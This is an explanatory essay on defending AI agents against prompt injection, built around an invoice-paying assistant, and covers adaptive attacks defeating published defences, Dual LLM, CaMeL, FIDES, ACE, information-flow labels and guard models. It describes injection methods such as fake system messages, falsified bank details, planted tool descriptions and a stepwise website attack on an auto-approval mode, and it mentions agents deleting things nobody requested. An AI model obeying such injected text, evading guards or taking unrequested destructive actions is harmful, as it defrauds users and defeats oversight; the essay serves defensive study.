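*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, retested twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had mostly used attacks that existed before the defence did, while the new tests let the attacker respond to each defence. Each automated attack repeatedly generated candidate texts, scored them against the defended model, kept the most promising and revised them. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

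Most of the twelve defences failed more than 90% of the time. These six were meant to stop prompt injection:

| Defence | Method | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to focus on it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Delimiters and fine-tuning | Every case tested |
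| MetaSecAlign | A successor to SecAlign | 96% (2% with the old attacks) |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |
| PIGuard | A separate detector | 71% |

Many successful texts were written to look like messages from the system or described the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's. Some contained nothing that looked like an attack. In a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants together succeeded every time.

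The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers didn't test them all in the same way. They also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and often feedback from the defence itself, which a fraudster who can only send emails lacks. But relying on a defence that works only while nobody studies it is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder warn against in their principle of open design. Nasr and colleagues add that failing to break a defence in testing never proves it robust.

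Recent models still vary widely in their resistance to prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's finding that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Training on more attacks doesn't always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that it left some agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times. OpenAI, which introduced the instruction hierarchy, has said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Even the most resistant models have nothing comparable to the processor's check on memory.

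### False data and useful instructions

Even if somebody built a model that never obeyed instructions in its data, false data could still mislead it. The fraudster could drop the orders from his email and write that the supplier's account number has changed, and the assistant would rely on that statement while carrying out the company's own order to pay the invoice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about tool calls, whose arguments can carry false data even if the agent follows no outside instruction. Prepared statements have this limit too. They prevent the database from running a supplier's name as a command, but they don't prevent it from looking up the wrong name.

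An attack of this kind has worked on Claude Code's automatic approval mode. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of the mode in which no prompt injection succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each. Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of attempts. Without giving any harmful orders, his website led the agent through a series of reasonable-looking steps until the agent ran his code.

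Perfect separation would also stop agents from doing useful work. To use an unfamiliar tool, an agent has to read and follow the documentation. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that is summarising a GitLab issue, finds that it depends on another issue, and decides to read that too. Nobody told it to, but the user would probably be pleased. Wallace and colleagues rejected a blanket ban on following lower-level instructions for this reason. An invoice is a hard case because "please pay within 30 days, quoting this reference" is an instruction from a stranger that the company wants its assistant to follow.

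So the agent has to accept some of the instructions it finds and reject others. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest judging them by where they came from and how far they would change the task. They compare the problem to programs that load new code while running, as browsers do all day. A typical web page brings in scripts from several other companies, and browsers have four ways to limit them:

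- With a Content Security Policy, the site's owner lists the sources from which the page may load scripts.
- The same-origin policy restricts which data a script can read.
- A sandboxed frame displays outside content in a separate compartment with fewer rights.
- Subresource Integrity compares a script with a fingerprint of the version that the site's developer approved, and the browser refuses it if they differ.

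None of these measures requires the browser to judge whether a script is malicious. An agent has few equivalents. A browser usually fetches each script from a known address, while a sentence in a model's context may have passed through an email, a summary and a stored memory. The context also has no compartment where a new instruction could act with fewer rights. The instruction hierarchy is the nearest equivalent, and it works only most of the time. A web page's owner also chooses its sources beforehand, whereas users often expect an agent to find its own.

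Part of this could carry over to AI agents. A company could keep fingerprints of the documentation for its payment tool and have the harness load only the approved version. That would cover instructions the company knows about in advance, but not a page the agent finds during a task.

### A boundary between processes

If engineers can't enforce a reliable boundary inside a component, they can split the component in two and enforce the boundary between the halves. The best-known example is OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers. Its server needs full control of the machine because it has to read the machine's secret key and start a session for any user. It also has to interpret complicated messages before verifying who sent them. In early versions, the same process did both, so a bug in the code that read the messages could give a stranger full control of the machine.

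In *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003), Niels Provos, Markus Friedl and Peter Honeyman described how they divided the work:

1. A privileged process, the monitor, starts a child process for each new connection. The child has almost no rights, and the only folder it can see is empty.
2. The child exchanges messages with the stranger and does the complicated interpreting.
3. When the child needs something that requires privileges, such as a signature made with the machine's key or a check of a password, it sends the monitor one of a short list of permitted requests.
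4. The monitor checks that the request is allowed at this stage and carries it out itself. The child never receives the key.
5. If the password is right, the monitor starts a new process that has only that user's rights, and the session continues there.

An attacker who takes over the first child can do little except send requests from the list. Provos and his colleagues reported that the design would have limited the damage from known flaws in earlier versions, including some discovered only after they built it. They called the design privilege separation, but despite the name, it is closer to least privilege than to Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key rule.

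### Two models and a controller

Simon Willison proposed a similar split for language models in 2023, the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model can request tool calls but never reads text from strangers. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools, and the design assumes that an attacker may control everything it outputs. An ordinary program, the controller, passes messages between them and runs the tools. With the invoice assistant, it could work like this:

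1. The user asks the assistant to pay the new stationery invoice, and the controller gives this request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the message. The controller fetches it, stores the text under the name EMAIL-1 and returns only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for the supplier, amount and invoice number from EMAIL-1.
4. The controller runs the quarantined model on the text. It stores the three answers as SUPPLIER-1, AMOUNT-1 and REF-1, and again returns only the names.
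5. The privileged model requests a lookup of SUPPLIER-1 in the register. The controller stores the result as ACCOUNT-1.
6. The privileged model requests a payment of AMOUNT-1 to ACCOUNT-1 with the reference REF-1. The controller fills in the real values and runs the payment tool.

The privileged model never receives any of the email's text, so nothing in the email can make it forward the register or make a second payment. This protection depends on the controller, which is short enough for people to check, rather than on how well either model resists manipulation. The controller can make an exception and pass on the quarantined model's answer when that answer must come from a fixed list, such as "invoice", "reminder" or "other", because a single word from the list can't contain an instruction.

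The quarantined model can still corrupt every value it returns. It can report €1,990 for an invoice of €1,840, name a different registered supplier, or label a reminder as a new invoice so that the company pays twice. If the user asks for a summary of the email, the quarantined model writes that too and could include a false warning with a fraudster's phone number.

The damage also depends on which values the company takes from the email. In the steps above, the account number comes from the register. If the quarantined model extracted it from the invoice instead, the email about a change of bank would still work, even though both models behaved as designed. CaMeL, a later design, attaches a record of origin to each value, so the controlling program can refuse such a payment.

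The pattern also requires someone to sort text correctly at the start. Narisetty and colleagues note that Willison himself pointed out that a user can be tricked into pasting a stranger's text into her own request, which sends it straight to the privileged model. The split also makes the assistant less flexible. If the email says the supplier has divided the order into two invoices, the privileged model can't adjust its plan because it can't read the email.

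OpenSSH's monitor has one advantage over the controller, which is that it can check any password the child passes on against the machine's own records and reject a false one. The controller can check a supplier's name against the register in the same way, but it can check the amount only if the company also gives it a record of what was ordered.

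## Can mandatory access control follow information through a model?

In the two-model design, the controller holds a set of named values such as SUPPLIER-1 and ACCOUNT-1. To enforce a rule like "an outside email may not choose who gets paid", it must also track where each value came from through several steps of computation. Mandatory access control (MAC) has rules for this, which researchers wrote in the 1970s for computers that held military secrets.

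### Secrecy and integrity

In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, put military classification into mathematical form. Every subject s and object o has a secrecy level, c(s) or c(o), on a scale from Unclassified to Top Secret. Two rules govern access:

- s may read o only if c(s) ≥ c(o)
- s may write to o only if c(o) ≥ c(s)

The first rule keeps a program with Secret clearance from reading a Top Secret file. The second stops a program with high clearance from writing an Unclassified memo. Without the second rule, a bug or a hidden instruction could cause a program that has legitimately read a Top Secret file to copy its contents to a file that anyone can read.

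Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed both rules in 1977 to protect data from corruption. Here i is the integrity level, which is higher for more trustworthy subjects and objects:

- s may read o only if i(o) ≥ i(s)
- s may write to o only if i(s) ≥ i(o)

Under these rules, a program that handles strangers' mail can't write to the supplier register, and a program that maintains the register can't read strangers' mail. That is too strict for an assistant whose job is to read invoices. Biba also described a low-water-mark variant, in which a subject may read anything, but after each read i(s) becomes the smaller of i(s) and i(o). A program that reads one outside email then has low integrity for the rest of its run and can no longer write to the register. Narisetty and colleagues apply the same idea to agents. Once a model has read untrusted text, it may not authorise an action that requires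 high integrity.

### Combining labels

Bell, LaPadula and Biba gave levels to whole programs and files. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) also covered the individual values inside a program. In her model, a ⊑ b means that information may flow from a place with label a to a place with label b. Any two labels have a join, a ⊔ b, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. If a program computes z from x and y, then

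label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

Two labels are enough for integrity, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). Trusted data may go anywhere that untrusted data may, so T ⊑ U. It follows that T ⊔ U = U, which means that a result derived from any untrusted data is also untrusted.

A secrecy label can be the set of people who may read a value. The join of two such labels is the set of people who appear in both. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read a contract, and Ben, Carla and David may read a price list, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

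### SELinux

Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), which the US National Security Agency released in 2000, applies MAC to ordinary programs. Each process and file has a label called a type, and the kernel lets a process access a file only if a central policy allows that access for their types. The policy might let the web server read web pages but not the file of encrypted passwords. If a bug gives an attacker control of the server, the kernel still blocks access to the password file, even if the server runs under the administrator's account.

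In 2019, researchers found a flaw in runc, a program that starts containers on many Linux machines. The flaw let a malicious container overwrite runc and take over the machine. Red Hat reported that SELinux's default settings blocked the attack on its version of Linux, because the policy didn't let processes in containers write to the runc file.

SELinux allows or denies access based on the type of the process and doesn't track which input led to which output. This is enough for a web server because it never needs the password file. The invoice assistant needs both the mailbox and the bank account, so the policy has to distinguish a payment caused by an email from one the user requested.

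### Tracing a payment

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the newest invoice from the stationery supplier. The company's policy requires a trusted payee but accepts an untrusted amount of up to €2,000.

| Value | Computed from | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user's own words | Trusted |
| Account number | The request and the supplier register | Trusted |
| Email text | An outside sender | Untrusted |
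| Amount and invoice number | The email text | Untrusted |

The payment has a trusted payee and an untrusted amount of €1,840, so the policy allows it. If the email announces a change of bank and the assistant takes the account number from it, the payee is untrusted and the checking code refuses the payment, however convincing the email is.

The result is different if the user asks the assistant to pay whatever invoices arrived today, because the supplier's name now comes from the email. The account number still comes from the register, but the email determined which entry the assistant looked up, so the number's label is T ⊔ U = U. The checking code therefore refuses the payment even if the invoice is genuine. This protects against false invoices, which could name any supplier in the register. But an assistant that can't pay until someone has named the supplier saves the company less work.

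Secrecy labels work similarly. If only the finance staff may read the bank balance, the assistant may not send a supplier any text that it computed from the balance.

### Why labels accumulate

The table treats the assistant as a program with separate variables, but a model computes each output from its whole context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes separating the flows from different sources inside a model as an open research challenge. Until someone solves it, the safe assumption is that every output carries the join of all the labels in the context. The context's label can only become more restrictive as messages arrive. One outside email makes every later tool call untrusted, including unrelated ones.

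Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, measured the drawbacks of this approach using AgentDojo, the benchmark of 97 tasks on which Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSandbox. The version Costa and colleagues used also has 36 attacker goals. A security test puts text containing one of these goals into data that the agent may read during a user's task. Short programs then check whether the user's task was completed and whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

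AgentDojo comes without labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. They then blocked actions that broke their label policies. An ordinary agent running on GPT-4o completed 93.3% of the Slack tasks without these checks but only 20.0% with them, even though nobody was attacking it.

### Keeping labels low

Designers can avoid some of this by keeping untrusted text out of the context where the model makes decisions, as the Dual LLM pattern does. Each context then has its own label. Costa and colleagues describe another method, which they did not use, that identifies the messages that influenced an answer and has the model regenerate the answer from those messages alone. The new answer carries only the labels of those messages.

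Two other remedies are deliberate exceptions to the rules. Endorsement changes a value's label from untrusted to trusted, as when an accountant checks a supplier's name against an order. Declassification makes a secret value less secret, as when a director decides to send the quarterly figures to the bank.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe an email with a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. The user can approve the ten actions one by one, or endorse the email once and let the agent carry them all out. Endorsing is quicker, but the user then vouches for everything in the email, including any instruction she overlooked. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, can ask for endorsement but not for declassification. They reason that whether private information may be shared depends on the situation, so the user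 should approve each action that shares it separately.

Designers can also limit how much untrusted information gets through. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice from n options carries at most log₂ n bits, which leaves little room for an attacker's instructions. Costa and colleagues add the type of an answer to its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted text.

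A single bit can still do damage. The answer to "Is this a new invoice?" can determine whether the company pays twice. Several answers together also carry more than one bit. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one of about a million possibilities, but the rule for combining labels still gives the whole set the label for a single yes or no.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), turns the Dual LLM pattern into a program with labels. It works like this:

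1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores tool results in variables that the privileged model never sees.
3. When the program needs information from free text, it sends a question to a quarantined model.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from, who may read it and which other values it depends on.
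5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the policy and either runs the call or refuses it.

For the stationery invoice, the plan could look like this:

```
account = look_up_account("stationery supplier")
email   = newest_email_from("stationery supplier")
amount  = ask_quarantined("What is the total in euros?", email)
pay(account, amount)
```

The email can influence the amount, but it can't add a fifth line. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may determine which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but it can't create a new one. The policies in step 5 separately protect against false data, such as a fraudster's account number.

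Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the choice of Python because features such as exceptions and a program's ability to examine itself while running make it hard to prove where information can flow. It recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions.

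### FIDES

CaMeL's planner commits to a program before any data arrives. FIDES, the design that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop and lets the model plan one step at a time:

1. The context starts as trusted and public, because it contains only the developer's instructions and the user's request.
2. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares each field's label with the context's label. If a field would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
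3. The model can use variable names in its next tool call. FIDES fills in the values, which keep their own labels.
4. The model can have a quarantined model answer a question about a variable. The answer goes into a new variable.
5. The model can also inspect a variable. The content then enters the context, whose label becomes the join of the two labels.
6. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against the policy.

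The first basic policy, like Biba's model, protects integrity by requiring a trusted decision for any action with consequences, such as a payment. The second, like Bell and LaPadula's, protects confidentiality by letting a message go out only if all its recipients are allowed to read its content. For tools that send data, a company can allow the action if either condition is met. A user's trusted request that the assistant send a confidential report to an outside auditor then counts as permission to release it.

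Costa and colleagues ran each test five times. The table shows the share of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked them.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

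FIDES regains part of the task completion lost to label checks, except in travel, where the policies allowed many of the tools in an untrusted context and FIDES's extra mechanisms mostly hindered the agent. On average, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with checks. With o1, a reasoning model that made better use of the variables, the difference was 16 points.

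Attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent without checks, and never against either agent with checks. FIDES without checks allowed 21, because nothing stopped the model from inspecting a hidden variable and following the instructions in it. These counts exclude cases that the researchers reviewed by hand and considered harmless or wrongly scored, such as attacks that only changed the wording of a text.

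The zero is narrower than it seems, because the policies in these tests required a trusted decision to call a tool but not trusted arguments. The email about a change of bank could still succeed if the assistant had already decided to pay and took the account number from a variable. To prevent this, a company would have to add its own rule about payees. The tests also left out restricted answer types, so the results don't show how well limits on bits work.

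Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of FIDES's designers, argue that comparing completed tasks is unfair to label checks. Developers usually make an ordinary agent safe by having a person approve every consequential action, while an agent with labels needs approval only for actions that fail the check. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with 32 when it had label checks and 19 for FIDES. PRUDENTIA, which builds on FIDES and tells the model about the labels and policies so it can plan around them, completed 59.1% of the tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent. The comparison assumes that people reject the harmful requests they see, although Kolluri and colleagues warn that frequent prompts lead people to approve without thinking.

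### ACE

CaMeL and FIDES trust the descriptions of their tools. In an assistant that can install apps from strangers, a description may contain an attack. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026) demonstrated this on IsolateGPT, an earlier design that runs each app in its own compartment. A user wanted to compare fares from two taxi apps. One app's description included an instruction to leave out the other, and the planner followed it. In another attack, an app returned a warning that all fare calculators were being used to distribute drugs, and the user got only an error message.

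ACE stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, after its three phases:

1. A model writes a plan from the user's request without seeing which apps are installed. The plan refers to imaginary apps, such as one that loads a document and one that summarises text.
2. ACE shortlists installed apps with similar descriptions. A model then decides, for each pair of an imaginary and an installed app, whether the second can do the first one's job. It judges each pair separately, so an app's description can't argue against a competitor. ACE analyses the finished plan before running it, and rejects any version that would let information flow where the policy forbids.
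3. Each app runs in isolation and receives only the data it needs for its step.

The plans use a restricted language similar to the one *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends. For example, programs can't leave a loop early, which makes them easier to analyse.

ACE blocked every attack in two benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, as well as the new attacks on IsolateGPT. It completed more than 80% of the tasks in a set of tool-use tests from LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. Both security benchmarks are simple, with one step per task and at most three tools. A malicious app with a well-written description could still get into the plan. ACE would limit which data the app received, but the app could return a false fare.

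### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

A fixed plan works only if the planner can anticipate the steps. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing data. Costa and colleagues also count tasks where the final answer depends on the data, and their percentages come to about 20 of the 97. By either count, AgentDojo favours designs that plan in advance.

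AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require new planning along the way. They take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Each contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a note on a checkout page with an instruction to log in first. The table shows results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

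| Defence | Tasks completed when not under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| DRIFT (starts with a plan but can revise it) | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 9.0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the three other models in the main comparison. This follows almost directly from the choice of tasks, since a planner that can't look at the data can't complete a task whose next step depends on it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how CaMeL would do on a real mixture of work, where many jobs are as predictable as paying a known supplier. It does show that CaMeL's 77% on AgentDojo doesn't extend to open-ended tasks.

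Li, Wen and colleagues conclude that training the model may be the more practical defence, because Meta SecAlign remained useful. But the 9.0% comes from one standard attack, and Nasr and colleagues broke the same defence with adapted attacks. The test also told agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which rules out endorsement. It did not include FIDES or PRUDENTIA.

### Labels that stop at the edge of an agent

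In the invoice office with a reader and a payer, labels can disappear when one agent hands work to the other, even if each agent tracks them correctly.

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without extra policies. A coordinating agent had to get information about job applicants from a database agent and have a notification agent send a summary to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database and coordinating agents correctly handled it as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent's program pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions from its user. The notification agent added a line to its plan and sent the data to the outside address as well as to Julie.

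The researchers also prove that, under mild assumptions, this weakness exists in every such hierarchy of agents that includes a tool with untrusted results. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark's attacks therefore rarely exploited the weakness, but an attacker who knows about it could target it. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

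### What the labels guarantee

Suppose that the initial labels are right, the policy expresses what the company wants, and the code that tracks and checks labels has no bugs. Then no wording in an email can add a step to a CaMeL plan, and no decision that a model makes in an untrusted context can lead to a payment in FIDES. This holds for any model and any attacker, which training can't guarantee. Narisetty and colleagues caution that researchers have tested these designs mostly with fixed attacks. An attacker who studies the system can look for a wrong label, a gap in the policy, or a bug in the code.

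The initial labels are one possible weakness. As in the Dual LLM pattern, a stranger's text counts as trusted once a user pastes it into her request. Microsoft now includes FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed version trusts data that someone forgot to label. A fail-safe default would treat that data as untrusted. Costa and colleagues mention that a company might relabel a document as trusted after an injection detector clears it. The label would then be only as reliable as the detector, and they warn that relabeling documents this way could weaken the guarantee.

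Information can also escape without anyone copying it. Suppose the assistant plans to pay an invoice today if the bank balance is above €50,000, and next week otherwise. Neither the payee nor the amount depends on the balance, so the payment passes the check. But a supplier who knows the plan can tell from the payment date whether the balance was above €50,000. Such a leak is called an implicit flow. FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy, which covers direct flows of data. To stop implicit flows as well, it would have to refuse almost any publicly visible action after reading a secret, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive. The guarantee also excludes side channels, such as the time an action takes or the length of a network message. CaMeL's developers demonstrated side channels in their own system.

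Labels also don't record whether a value is correct. An amount the quarantined model misread has the same label as a correct one, so only the payment limit can catch it. Mistakes on trusted data get even less scrutiny. In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change her password if it found a suspicious transaction. Without looking at the hidden transaction descriptions, the agent decided that a large amount was suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed this because amounts were trusted data.

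Kolluri and colleagues accept that label checks can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks, because the checks don't catch a model that misunderstands its task. The PocketOS deletion was this kind of error. It involved no text from an attacker, so a check for untrusted data would probably have allowed it.

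## Can one model guard another?

A colleague watching the PocketOS agent would probably have stopped it, because nobody had asked for a deletion. Label checks and budgets don't take into account whether anyone asked for an action, so some developers add a guard, a second model that reads each proposed action and approves or blocks it before it runs.

A guard can apply rules about meaning that nobody knows how to write as code. A programmer writing code to stop the invoice assistant from paying a reminder as if it were a new bill would have to define what a reminder looks like in every supplier's layout and language. A guard needs only a sentence telling it to block a second payment for the same bill. It can also compare an action with what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared cluster of computers.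 The agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. The user had never named that job, and it could have belonged to someone else.

But a company that relies on a guard to stop wrong payments has put a model back into its trusted computing base. If the guard wrongly approves a payment, the policy fails, just as it would with a faulty kernel.

### A trusted part that is sometimes wrong

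A guard model makes the trusted computing base probabilistic. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to relying on a no-execute bit that works only some of the time. They also point out that a model computes with continuous quantities instead of a fixed set of instructions, so an attacker can use optimisation to search for text that the guard will approve.

But cryptography also relies on checks that can fail. A bank can confirm that a payment order came from its customer by checking an authentication tag, a number computed from the order and a secret key. If the tag has 128 bits, a forger who doesn't know the key has one chance in 2^128 of guessing the tag. Even at a trillion guesses a second for a century, the forger would have about one chance in a hundred million billion of succeeding. The bank's trusted computing base is therefore probabilistic too, and people accept this because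 the chance of failure is so small.

The bank can calculate that chance by relying on the stated assumption that no practical method of forging tags is much better than guessing. Cryptographers test such assumptions in public for years. While the assumption holds, the limit applies to every order, including whichever one the forger chooses. A guard's error rate, by contrast, is an average over the tested cases. An attacker can choose a different case, and no assumption limits how often the guard will be wrong about it.

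So the objection holds, but a probabilistic defense can still be good enough. A no-execute bit that failed once in 2^128 attempts, whatever the attacker did, would be adequate for any computer. The objection is also weaker when nobody is attacking. If next month's invoices resemble those in the test, the guard's average error rate is a reasonable forecast of how many ordinary mistakes it will miss.

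Christodorescu and colleagues suggest correcting a model's decisions with information that doesn't come from a model. Their example is SkillFence, which uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant that has misunderstood a command. Similarly, an invoice guard could receive the matching purchase order from the company's records.

### Work factor

Even without a guarantee, a guard might make an attack take more resources than the attacker has. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "work factor" for the resources needed to get around a mechanism compared with those of a potential attacker. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That may be enough if the attacker has to type each guess at a terminal, but a computer that can try a million guesses a second needs less than half a second to try them all.

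They had reservations about the idea because many protection mechanisms don't allow such a calculation. No sequence of memory addresses gets past a correct base-and-bound check, so the attacker has to wait for a hardware failure or search for a mistake in the implementation. Nobody can reliably estimate how long either will take.

A guard model offers less assurance than a correct memory check or a password. Unlike the memory check, it can fail under systematic attack, as Nasr and colleagues found when they adapted their attacks to published defences. And unlike with a password, nobody can count the possibilities an attacker would have to try, so the best available estimate of a guard's strength is how long testers took to get past it. That estimate can change suddenly, as it did when Johann Rehberger got past Claude Code's automatic approval mode after a commissioned test had found no successful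 attack. A text that fools a widely used guard might also work against many of its customers, whereas a guessed password opens one account.

Developers can limit the number of attempts with ordinary code. Claude Code stops relying on its guard and goes back to asking the user after the guard blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. Such a limit gives less protection if the attacker can buy the same product and practise on his own copy, where he can start a new session whenever he likes.

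### Two keys and one deception

In the invoice office, the model gets 0.2% of 1,000 payments wrong, or two a month. If a guard misses a share m of these errors, the expected number of wrong payments is

n × p × m

where n is the number of payments and p is the model's error rate. The value of m has to come from the errors this model makes, because a guard may do much better on somebody else's test set.

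| Guard | Share of errors missed | Expected wrong payments a month | Worst-case damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2 | €650,000 |
| Errs independently of the model | 10% | 0.2 | €650,000 |
| Often errs on the same cases | 60% | 1.2 | €650,000 |

The guard in the last row could be the same program as the one above it. Suppose it misses 10% of the errors on ordinary invoices, but some suppliers use a layout that both models misread every time. If five out of nine errors come from those suppliers, the guard misses 60% overall. A developer who tested it only on ordinary invoices would expect one wrong payment every five months, but there would be six in that time.

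Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege also depends on independence, since a second key adds no protection if someone can get both keys with one deception. If the assistant and its guard both read the email about a change of bank account, the same lie can mislead both. A company can reduce this risk by giving the guard different information, such as the user's request and the supplier register but not the email. It could also choose a guard from another developer, but that helps only if different models make different mistakes.

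### Twenty-seven programs

Software engineers had the same hope for programs written by different people. In N-version programming, several teams each write their own version of a program, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand and fail independently, both fail on only one in a million. Engineers got the idea from the success of spare parts in hardware, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that the comparison is doubtful because hardware parts wear out independently, whereas programs fail through mistakes in their design.

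Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption with 27 programs written by students, nine from the University of Virginia and 18 from the University of California at Irvine. All worked from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th, extensively tested program.

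Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed in the same test 1,255 times, and in two of those tests eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, at least two would have been expected to fail together in only about 126 tests.

A program's low overall failure rate may not show how well it would guard against another program's mistakes. Program 20, from Irvine, failed on fewer than one input in a thousand, but it failed on all 323 inputs where program 8, from Virginia, failed. This pair is extreme, and two programs can fail on the same input with different wrong answers, which a comparison would reveal.

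The students had made similar mistakes separately. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle between them, which should be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds the numbers. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other students' programs. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, and suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

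They cautioned that the result came from one application, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. They also did not conclude that redundancy is useless. A vote among all 27 programs would have been right in every test, because no more than eight ever failed together. But the experiment showed that the reliability of the group cannot be predicted by multiplying individual failure rates. Butler and Finelli go further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

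Engineers have also used a second program to detect errors instead of outvoting them, which is closer to what a guard does. Knight and Leveson describe the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310, which ran two programs at once. If their results differed by too much, the system disconnected, and backup procedures let the crew fly and land safely. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Such a system can tolerate any mistake that only one program makes, but it misses a mistake that both make in the same way.

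### Mistakes that models share

Language models may have more in common than those students, since developers train many of them on similar text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The researchers used results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and had 20 models rate how well job applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions.

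| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. Using a guard from another company therefore helps less than one might hope, particularly if both models are accurate. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

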